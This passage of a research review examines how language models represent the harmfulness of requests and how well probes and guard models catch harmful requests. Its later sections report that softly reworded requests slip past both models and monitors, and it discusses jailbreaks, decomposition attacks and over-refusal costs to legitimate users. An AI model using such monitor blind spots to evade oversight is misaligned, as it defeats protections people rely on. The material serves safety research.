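When researchers read the harmfulness of requests, it looks less unified. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, including employment scams and racial hate. Each probe's weights give a direction. To see how many dimensions these directions occupied, they calculated the effective rank, which is the smallest m for which

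(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

where the σ's are singular values, as in the formula for stable rank. The answer was 1 in every layer but one. If the 55 directions were equally long and equally similar to one another, this would require a cosine similarity of at least 0.949 between each pair.

That looks like a single harmfulness direction, but the result may partly reflect how Shah and colleagues built the probes. They used only ten harmful prompts per category and compared them with prompts from one general collection of harmless instructions, so all 55 probes could have learned largely to recognise that same collection. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on similar data but only 65% on unfamiliar data, and the weapons probe gave high scores to the words "Halifax" and "the".

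After each direction was removed, a new probe trained on what was left was also highly accurate. The activations must therefore have contained further information that distinguished the harmful prompts, even though the first set of directions was almost one-dimensional.

An exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B found more variety among types of harm. It used 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories and calculated a direction for each category at 39 points during training. The directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed fairly close together, while the direction for privacy violations remained apart from them. The directions for hate speech and discrimination fell between that group and privacy violations. All seven partly overlapped with a general harm direction but remained distinct from it throughout training.

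Some of this structure was visible at the very start of training, before the model could have learned what the words meant. The directions already separated familiar harmful and harmless prompts well, but rewriting the prompts in different vocabulary reduced the early AUROC from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. Part of the structure therefore reflects the words people use in harmful requests rather than the harms themselves.

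### Content or grammar?

Grammar can also affect these readings. A forum post describes an experiment that tested 80 matched sentences on nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. The sentences came in sets of four. One pair asked for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the other stated that people can make bombs or candles from household materials. This design separated harmful content from grammatical form (command or statement).

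The experiment projected each sentence onto a direction derived from refusal and compliance phrases. It measured the effect of each factor by its partial η²,

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error)

where SS_factor is the variation due to that factor and SS_error is the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. The average was 0.638 for grammatical form and 0.083 for content. Taken at face value, these averages mean that form accounted for about 19 times as much variation as content, since 0.638/0.362 is about 19 times 0.083/0.917. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version even scored higher than the harmful one.

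This is a good reason to be wary of that particular direction, but it is weaker evidence against the work by Arditi and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues. They ran models on whole harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations at particular tokens, and tested whether the resulting directions changed the model's behaviour. The forum experiment used 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaged the activations over all tokens, and took the main direction in which the differences varied. It included no reported steering test. Refusals and compliant answers tend to differ in grammar, so a direction based on those phrases could easily pick up grammatical form.

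A second attempt used only commands, subtracting "make a candle" from "make a bomb" and so on, but form still had a much larger effect than content (partial η² of 0.613 against 0.006). However, principal component analysis, the method used, normally subtracts the average difference between harmful and neutral requests before it looks for variation, whereas a mean-difference direction keeps that average. If the experiment used the usual version, it may have discarded most of the shared harmful content before measuring it.

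Ball and colleagues' method partly guards against the problem, because their harmless questions kept most of the wording and structure of the harmful ones. Even so, a harmful command and a harmful statement may call for different responses. A model that treats "make a bomb" differently from a sentence about bombs may be distinguishing a request from a description, and that difference is not only grammatical.

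### From reading harm to causing behaviour

It is well established that a classifier can use a model's activations to predict whether an ordinary request is labeled harmful. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) did this with a single direction in each of 12 small models, with an average AUROC of 0.982. Some of the models had no chat training. In others, the refusal direction had been removed from the weights, which changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. The information about harmfulness therefore does not depend on the model's ability to refuse.

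High accuracy alone does not show that the direction represents harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, one set of harmful requests always ended in a full stop, while the harmless ones rarely did. Final punctuation alone would have separated those sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so the study removed that punctuation first. The direction still depended on how the study extracted activations. Taking each coordinate's highest value across the tokens gave a direction about 73° from the one at the last template token, a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Both directions separated harmful from harmless requests very well, so we cannot tell from accuracy which one the model uses, if either.

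To show that a harm reading causes behaviour, researchers have to change the reading and check whether the behaviour changes too. Zhao and colleagues' steering test shows that artificial changes to the reading can alter a model's answers. It is less certain how much the reading matters in ordinary use. In the OLMo study, steering towards harmfulness sometimes made refusal almost universal, but steering the other way reduced refusals only modestly. When Shah and colleagues removed all 55 of their directions from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests changed only from 89% to 91%. Safe behaviour hardly depended on the information in those directions, even though it could be read from the model.

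*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives more direct evidence that refusal uses a harm signal. The experiment changed activations within a small set of dimensions that carry moral information. Changing only the harm direction had nearly the same effect on refusal as changing the whole set. Any contribution from the other moral information was too small to measure reliably. But changing the whole set had an effect of only about 0.03, so most of what determines a refusal may lie outside it.

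None of these experiments tests whether the reading tracks actual danger. Their labels describe what a request asks for, so the label is the same whether the model goes on to give working instructions or useless ones. The reading is also taken at the last instruction token, before any answer exists. Mishra and colleagues found that ordinary text classifiers trained on the same examples detected harm about as well overall as probes at the instruction token. The probes may therefore be detecting little more than how harmful the wording looks.

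## Does the model's representation settle how dangerous an answer is?

A model's activations cannot determine how dangerous an answer is, because the danger depends partly on who receives it. If a security engineer and a criminal send the same request and get the same answer, the activations are the same too. At best, the activations reflect the average danger across the people likely to ask. Changing a small part of the answer can change even that average a great deal.

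### The same text from two people

Let x be the text of a request and its answer, h(x) the model's activations on that text, and D(x, u) the actual danger of giving the answer to user u. A monitor computes a score g(h(x)). Suppose a defender and an attacker send the same request and would get the same answer, and D is 0 for the defender and 1 for the attacker. The monitor gives both the same score, so that score must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

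This is a worse problem than steepness. The Lipschitz condition would require

|0 − 1| ≤ L · 0

and no value of L satisfies that, however large. Actual danger is not a function of the activations at all, and neither a bigger model nor a better probe can make it one.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made the practical case for this view in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email, for example, may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to open a link, as ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

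Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still think it is reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because refusing those does much less harm than refusing to write emails. So a safeguard that ignores context can be worth having if its mistaken refusals do little harm.

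How dangerous an answer is depends on the state of the world as well as on the user. A description of a software flaw becomes less dangerous once most people have installed the fix, even though the text hasn't changed.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with this less than the papers' titles suggest, since they also say that training models to refuse is useful. Their argument implies a limit on how accurate a model's decisions can be, but a safeguard that is sometimes wrong can still prevent a lot of harm. If nine in ten people who send a certain request are attackers, refusing it is probably right, even though it is unfair to the tenth person.

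Harm can also arise only when someone combines answers that are each harmless, so examining a single request cannot reveal it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that nothing a service computes from its record of requests, including activations, can show whether apparently separate users are pooling their answers.

### Average danger

A model can still represent how dangerous an answer is on average:

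D̄(x) = the sum over users u of P(u | x) · D(x, u)

Here P(u | x) is the probability that the text x came from user u. This average is a function of the text, so activations can in principle contain it. Models have some basis for estimating it, because people with different aims tend to ask different questions and word them differently.

A monitor can have low average error and still be unable to find attackers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who send identical text is an attacker, with D = 1 for the attacker and D = 0 for everyone else. Scoring everyone at 0.001 gives the lowest possible mean squared error, which is 0.001 × 0.999, or just under 0.001. But the attacker gets the same score as the other 999 people, so the monitor's AUROC within this group is 0.5.

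The average also depends on who the users are. The same question about a dangerous drug dose may carry little risk in a product for hospital pharmacists and more in a public chatbot. A probe tuned for one product could therefore be badly calibrated for another, even with the same model and questions.

### Adding information about the user

The obvious remedy is to find out who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that ordinary safeguards already try to do this, but they infer the user's situation from what the user writes, and anyone can claim to be a virologist. Wybitul proposes relying instead on information that is hard to fake, such as an employer's confirmation that the user works there.

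In the proposed system, a classifier first determines whether an answer falls into a risk category, such as advanced virology. The system then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. It still refuses clearly harmful requests, whatever the user's credentials. Activations may be enough to determine whether an answer contains advanced virology, because that is a fact about the text. The system uses another source to check whether the user works at a virology laboratory.

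The line between categories could still be abrupt. To soften it, Wybitul suggests letting the model continue in borderline cases while the system logs the conversation for review. The paper also sketches a new kind of classifier, in which the model keeps specialist knowledge in a small gated module, and opening the gate triggers the credentials check. A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, but this gate would open because answering required the knowledge behind it. The design is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiments.

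To illustrate how much verification could help, suppose 100,000 people ask the same question about malware, and 100 of them are attackers who would each use the answer to cause $50,000 of damage. The other 99,900 would each gain $20 from it. Everyone applies for verification, and 90% of the legitimate users and 5% of the attackers pass.

| Group | Legitimate users | Attackers | Average damage per answer |
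|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99,900 | 100 | $50 |
| Verified | 89,910 | 5 | $2.78 |
| Not verified | 9,990 | 95 | $471 |

The request is the same in every row. Without verification, the average damage is greater than the average benefit, so the best policy is to refuse everyone. With verification, the company can answer about 90% of legitimate users at little risk. In reality, many innocent people would never apply, so the unverified group would look less suspicious than it does here.

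### Verified access in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes like this for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as moving from restricting what models do towards verifying who can use them.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks on systems, such as penetration testing. According to OpenAI, the same model can behave differently depending on the customer's level:

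| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Customers turn on the reduced refusals through a setting outside the prompt, which works only for approved accounts. Writing "I am a penetration tester" in the prompt does not have the same effect. Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity and use a physical security key. Red is generally open only to organisations. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers because of concerns about how it could be misused.

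Approval changes little if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced, mostly dual-use security requests. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate system that screens requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

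These figures support both sides of the argument about model properties. Cullen is right that safeguards inside a model can matter, since the model's training accounted for almost all of the difference. But the request didn't show either model whether the person asking had permission, so OpenAI offers the more permissive model only to customers it has approved.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals, who must show government identification. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them. In-house teams that apply must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves each test in advance. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

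Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request that states a malicious aim. In the last case, the text of the request provides the missing information about the user.

Verification narrows the range of likely users, but it can't show what a particular person will do with an answer. An approved employee could misuse it, and someone who stole an approved account would get its permissions, which is presumably why both companies have strict sign-in rules. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such reviews are easier than judging requests one at a time, because an account's history may contain hundreds of queries and analysts may already have evidence of an attack.

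Biology safeguards have also caused problems for legitimate users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and it gives selected institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic has also loosened its rules, regardless of who the user is. In August 2026 it cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Loosening the rules this way can let through many harmless requests, but it can't distinguish between good and bad users who ask the same thing.

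### Missing steps and bottlenecks

Even for one known user, danger may not rise steadily as an answer becomes more complete. Suppose a harmful project has n necessary steps, and the person has an independent probability pᵢ of managing each one. The chance of completing the project is

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

The value of help with one step therefore depends on all the others. Suppose there are three steps, and an answer raises the probability of completing the first from 0.1 to 0.9. If the probabilities for the other two are 0.9 and 0.01, the chance of success rises from 0.09% to 0.81%. If they are both 0.9, it rises from 8.1% to 72.9%. The same answer adds 90 times as much danger in the second case, because the person has no other serious obstacle.

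Software security has similar bottlenecks. OpenAI describes a flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The software wrongly skipped a safety check, which could let an attacker overwrite memory. The damage would generally have stayed within a protected area, called a sandbox, unless the attacker also knew of a second flaw, which the model found as well. Information about the first flaw is much more dangerous to someone who already knows of the second. Google has since fixed the problem.

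Biology has physical bottlenecks too. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that dangerous biological information was already easy to find and that the practical work was the hard part. They criticised studies that tested only whether AI helped people gather information. Randomised trials can test whether AI helps with the practical work by giving some novices a chatbot and others only the internet.

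*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in a real laboratory. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference is about four people versus five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

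The effect was much clearer on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two trials used different people and tasks, so we can't subtract one result from the other. But the product formula predicts this contrast if models help greatly with knowledge and less with manual skill. Under that formula, much better answers can increase danger only slightly while the physical bottleneck remains.

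Both trials are already dated. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and current models may help more with practical problems.

Cyberattacks may have fewer physical bottlenecks, because a model can help with many of the steps directly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm occurs with AI than without it, and examines cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The report covers real attackers rather than volunteers in a trial, but it has no control group, so Anthropic has to estimate what each attacker would have done without AI.

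### Tiny edits with large effects

A missing step can be a whole procedure or a single character. Suppose a program should read items 0 to n − 1 from a list. If it loops while i ≤ n instead of i < n, it reads past the end of the list, which in some programs is a serious security flaw.

If the code is 1,000 characters long and we measure distance as the fraction of characters that differ, the two versions are 0.001 apart. If we score the safe version 0 and the flawed one 1, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 1,000.

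Researchers have collected many real pairs of this kind. PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, includes functions from before and after programmers fixed a security flaw. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. The researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and say whether each version was vulnerable:

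| GPT-4's verdict on the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions classified correctly | 12.9% |
| Both called vulnerable | 54.3% |
| Both called safe | 24.5% |
| Each version given the other's label | 8.3% |

GPT-4 gave the two versions the same label in 79% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each version would label both correctly in about 25% of pairs, roughly twice as often as GPT-4 did. The model seems to have responded mostly to what the versions had in common, as we would expect if it treated similar code as similarly dangerous.

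Current models are far better than GPT-4 at finding flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. Agents like this can spend a long time investigating a program and test whether a suspected flaw is real, but a probe uses only the model's activations as it reads the text. So a model may be able to discover that, of two similar pieces of code, one is far more dangerous than the other, while a probe on the same model still gives them similar scores.

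A sufficiently careful reader can work out from the code whether the program reads past the end of its list, so better models can learn to handle steep changes of this kind. A user's hidden intentions are a different kind of problem, because models can't learn to tell apart two people who send exactly the same text.

Medicinal chemists know a similar problem as activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different strength as drugs. Guha and Van Drie (2008), in *Structure–Activity Landscape Index*, measured the steepness of a cliff between molecules i and j as

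|Aᵢ − Aⱼ| / (1 − sim(i, j))

where A is a molecule's activity and sim is the similarity of the two structures, from 0 to 1. If we treat 1 − sim as a distance, this is the same ratio that sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Activity is usually on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold difference counts as 2. Between molecules with a similarity of 0.95, that gives a steepness of 40.

Cliffs are hard for machine learning too. In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) tested 24 methods on data for 30 drug targets, and all did poorly on molecules on cliffs. Methods that used chemists' standard descriptions of molecules did better than more complex deep learning methods that learned their own. A learned representation does not automatically place molecules with different effects far apart.

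### How useful are jailbroken answers?

Small errors can also make an answer much less dangerous than a grader judges it to be. Researchers can't safely or easily check whether most harmful instructions work, so in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied harmless questions. They made models refuse topics such as mathematics, where every question has a known answer. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the models' answers were correct.

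They defined the jailbreak tax as

(A₀ − A_J) / A₀

where A₀ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the topic, and A_J is the accuracy of the answers that the jailbreak obtained. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. Across eight jailbreaks and five sets of questions, the researchers found a fairly consistent loss of accuracy, but its size varied widely. In the worst case, a jailbreak that got past the refusals in mathematics cut accuracy by 92%.

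A modest loss of accuracy can matter a great deal in a long task. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must be correct, and a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 80%. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is correct falls from 60% to 11%. An expert might notice and correct the mistakes, but a novice might not, so the loss of accuracy probably protects more against people who rely heavily on the model.

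Relying on this protection would be unwise. Some jailbreaks had a small tax, and the models in the study are now old. The experiment also made models refuse questions they would normally answer, and the effect could differ for requests that models learn to refuse during ordinary safety training.

OpenAI's tests also show a difference between willingness and skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always refused. OpenAI reports that it did better than Sol on a test of turning a known flaw into a working attack, but worse on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, possibly because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed. The rise in compliance from 2% to 95% therefore does not measure how much more capable an attacker would become.

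### Removing dual-use knowledge

Developers can also limit danger by removing knowledge from the model. Unlike refusal, this doesn't require the model to recognise a harmful request, and rewording the request won't help if the model lacks the knowledge. But Wybitul points out that removal ignores context, so defenders and legitimate researchers lose access to it too.

Unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, using multiple-choice questions related to hazardous knowledge. Their method lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

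But a model that fails such a test may still contain the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2025) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others. On these other facts, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Unlearning had made much of the information harder to reach without removing it.

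Keeping the material out of training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering may offer less protection when a model can search the web.

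Developers who filter training data also have to decide which documents to leave out. This raises the same dual-use problem as monitoring, since the same textbook can train a doctor or help an attacker. But developers decide once, before training, and can take more time than a monitor has during a conversation.

Removing material from training may also do little to offset the general progress of models. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled its failure rate, but the model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which got 33%.

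## Do safety classifiers and activation monitors catch reworded requests?

Most monitors that researchers have tested miss many harmful requests that do not state their aim plainly, especially those the model is willing to answer. Training a monitor on reworded examples fixes much of this problem but usually causes more false alarms. Anthropic and Google report better results from the monitors they developed for real use, but these monitors cover narrow subjects and were tested differently.

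A smooth monitor can fail in two ways. It may score one wording of a request high and another low if their activations are very different, and rewording harmful requests tests for this. It must also give similar scores to two requests with very similar activations, even if their purposes are opposite. Comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic tests for this second problem.

### One request at three levels of explicitness

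Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each request has an indirect version that implies its aim, a direct version that states it plainly and a blunt version with no softening. One of the three is the original wording, and Claude wrote the other two.

Two people reviewed 100 of these sets and judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of them. They identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but ranked all three versions in the intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The contrast between the indirect version and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between the direct and blunt versions.

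Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Qwen3-32B, another open model, answered 27, 114 and 482, respectively.

Gemma refused 344 requests every time they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these requests (86%), two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. The graders compared the answers with the original request, so a harmless reply to a vague question would not have counted. Two people checked 200 of the answers and thought nearly all of them were usable answers to the original requests.

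These reversals do not show that the chance of compliance jumps. If every indirect request had a 9% chance of an answer on each attempt, about 340 of the 647 would get at least one answer in eight attempts. For the blunt requests, a chance of about 0.2% per attempt would explain the result. The real chances must vary between requests, but a moderate rise per attempt could account for many of the reversals. The versions also differ widely in wording, so the study does not measure the effect of a small edit.

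Indirect requests might deserve lower scores, because the average danger of answering a text depends on who sends it, and people who only hint at an aim may more often be innocent than people who state a criminal one. Karne held the request fixed across phrasings but did not control for who would use each phrasing. Still, an attacker who asks indirectly gets the same help from the answer as one who asks bluntly.

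### Monitors and models miss the same requests

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were guard models, which took only the text as input. The other three used Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and Latent Guard. Each monitor used a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

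| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Missed, out of the 344 reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 87% | 261 |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests as the wording became softer, while the model answered more of them. Even among the indirect requests, the monitors flagged more of those that Gemma refused than of those it answered, where a monitor is needed most. The linear probe flagged 67% of the refused requests but only 21% of the answered ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% and 4%. The best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, had the smallest gap, at 63% and 55%.

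A high AUROC can hide this weakness. The linear probe's AUROC on the indirect requests was 0.91. A harmful request that scores above 95% of harmless prompts raises the AUROC, but it still goes unflagged if the threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts.

Accepting more false positives helped some monitors more than others. With thresholds that flagged 10% of the harmless prompts, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests, while Llama Guard 3 missed 272. A threshold's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless text it is measured on. The thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from another collection of real conversations. Resetting the linear probe's threshold to flag 1% of that collection raised its misses from 270 to 326.

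Combining monitors did not help much either. Karne held each combination to the same 1% false-alarm rate. No pair that flagged a request whenever either monitor did was better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and the best such pair missed 163 of the 344 requests. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped in one case, cutting the misses to 133. All seven monitors together missed 184. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same request more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

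### What the monitors respond to

How explicit a request is also affects the harm signal inside the model. Karne calculated a harmfulness direction for Gemma and measured each request's position along it in standard deviations of harmless prompts. In the 344 reversals, this reading was an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower for a softer version that Gemma answered than for the blunt version. Latent Guard uses the same reading, with a threshold of 2.1. The indirect requests that Gemma answered averaged 1.2, so most of them fell below the threshold.

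To test whether explicitness itself changes a guard's verdict, Karne altered the activations of Qwen3Guard while it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. At each of eight layers, half of the requests supplied the average shift in activation from indirect to blunt wording. For the other half, each token's activation h became

h + α · s · e

where e is the direction of that shift and s is its average length. At α = 1, the activation moves by one average step from indirect to blunt, although the text has not changed. The table shows the share of requests that the guard flagged.

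| α | Explicitness direction | Same, with harm direction removed | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The direction calculated from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests worked almost as well as the one from harmful requests, so Qwen3Guard seems to treat bluntness itself as evidence of harm. Karne is more cautious, because the experiment covers one guard and one way of finding directions, and removing a single harm direction may leave other harm information in place. The experiment also altered only harmful requests, so it does not show how many harmless ones the guard would flag after the same change.

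On average, flagging rose fairly steadily with the size of the push. As with refusal, it could still have changed abruptly for individual requests, at different points for different requests.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes rely heavily on phrasing. They trained probes on pairs of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, and got at least 98% accuracy on new examples from the same datasets. On two unfamiliar datasets of only harmful requests, the same kind of probe detected between 0% and 43% of the requests, depending on the model and the training data. These figures use a fixed threshold, so some of the drop could come from the threshold not suiting the new data. The probes might still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

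In a second, more direct test of phrasing, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes labelled between 63% and 92% of the resulting harmless sentences as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased a sample of these sentences to change their structure as well, the probes correctly labelled at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes had therefore largely learned how the harmful examples were phrased.

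The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was harmful. Three models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in two harmful collections and 99.8% in two harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but the comparison did not include the altered sentences, and the original collections are easy to tell apart. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached between 84% and 100% accuracy on similar pairs of collections.

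### Judging the request or predicting the refusal?

A monitor on a model's activations could detect that a request is harmful, or it could detect that the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues describe the score as a mixture,

score = a · J + b · P + error

where J is a judgment of the request and P is the model's tendency to refuse it. If b is large compared with a, the monitor is a poor safeguard against the model's own mistakes, because a wording that makes the model willing to answer also lowers the score. We can't calculate a and b from the score alone, since J and P depend on many of the same features of the request. The researchers instead looked at requests that some models refused and others answered, using the measure Π described earlier, which is positive when each model's score follows its own refusals.

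They tested 38 activation readers, which differed in method, training set and token position, and 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, all reworded from existing ones. Some of the harmless requests had alarming words added, and others were wrapped in the kind of text that people use in jailbreaks.

Mishra and colleagues used the model's own refusals as a baseline monitor. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each reader's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model refused. The table gives the median across models, with the probes and text classifiers trained on 2,000 examples of each kind.

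| What flags the request | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 32% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 35% |
| Small neural network probe, last instruction token | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
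| Latent Guard, last template token | 44% |

Latent Guard did best at the last template token, just before the answer begins. The difference between the medians across models, 44% and 32%, overstates the benefit. Computed model by model, the gain over refusal had a median of only about 7 percentage points.

The late reading followed the model's decision closely, with a Π of 0.42 on this test set, compared with 0.05 for Latent Guard at the last instruction token. Of all 38 readers, every one with a Π of at least 0.25 caught more than the model's refusal did in most models, and none with a Π of 0.18 or less did so consistently.

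A reading of the model's decision can catch more than the decision itself because it also registers when the model came close to refusing. The refusal labels were also crude, since they came from searching for set phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. A separate check of 135 responses that this method had counted as answers to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the gain may therefore come from refusals that the phrase search missed, rather than from harmful requests that the model answered. However, when the researchers read the openings of 12 supposed answers to requests that the late reading had flagged, three or four complied outright.

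The linear probe's gain over refusal fell from 8 percentage points with 100 training examples of each kind to −2.5 points with 2,000, which supports the same interpretation. If the late activations mainly contained a judgment of harm, more examples labelled by harm should have improved the probe. Instead, the extra labels led the probe to rely less on the refusal signal that had made it effective.

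The earlier reading is more independent of the model's decision, but it is too weak to be a good check. Its one clear success came when the researchers set the thresholds using only harmless requests with alarming words. The linear probe at the instruction token then caught 47 percentage points more than refusal did, and classifiers on sentence embeddings did not match it. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests with jailbreak-style wrapping, while the models refused about 4% of them.

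Mishra and colleagues think explicitness, as Karne describes it, can explain why the earlier reading is weak. The late reading is weak because it reflects the decision that let the request through. In one group of 750 reworded harmful requests, three models each answered between 366 and 568 requests that neither Latent Guard reading nor Llama Guard 3 flagged.

The text of these requests contains enough information to catch more of them. The researchers also tried a commercial classifier called Jev, which received a written definition of harm but no data on the models' activations or behaviour. It caught 67% of the harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate. Its developer has not published its size or training data, so we can't tell why it did better.

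### Similar requests with opposite purposes

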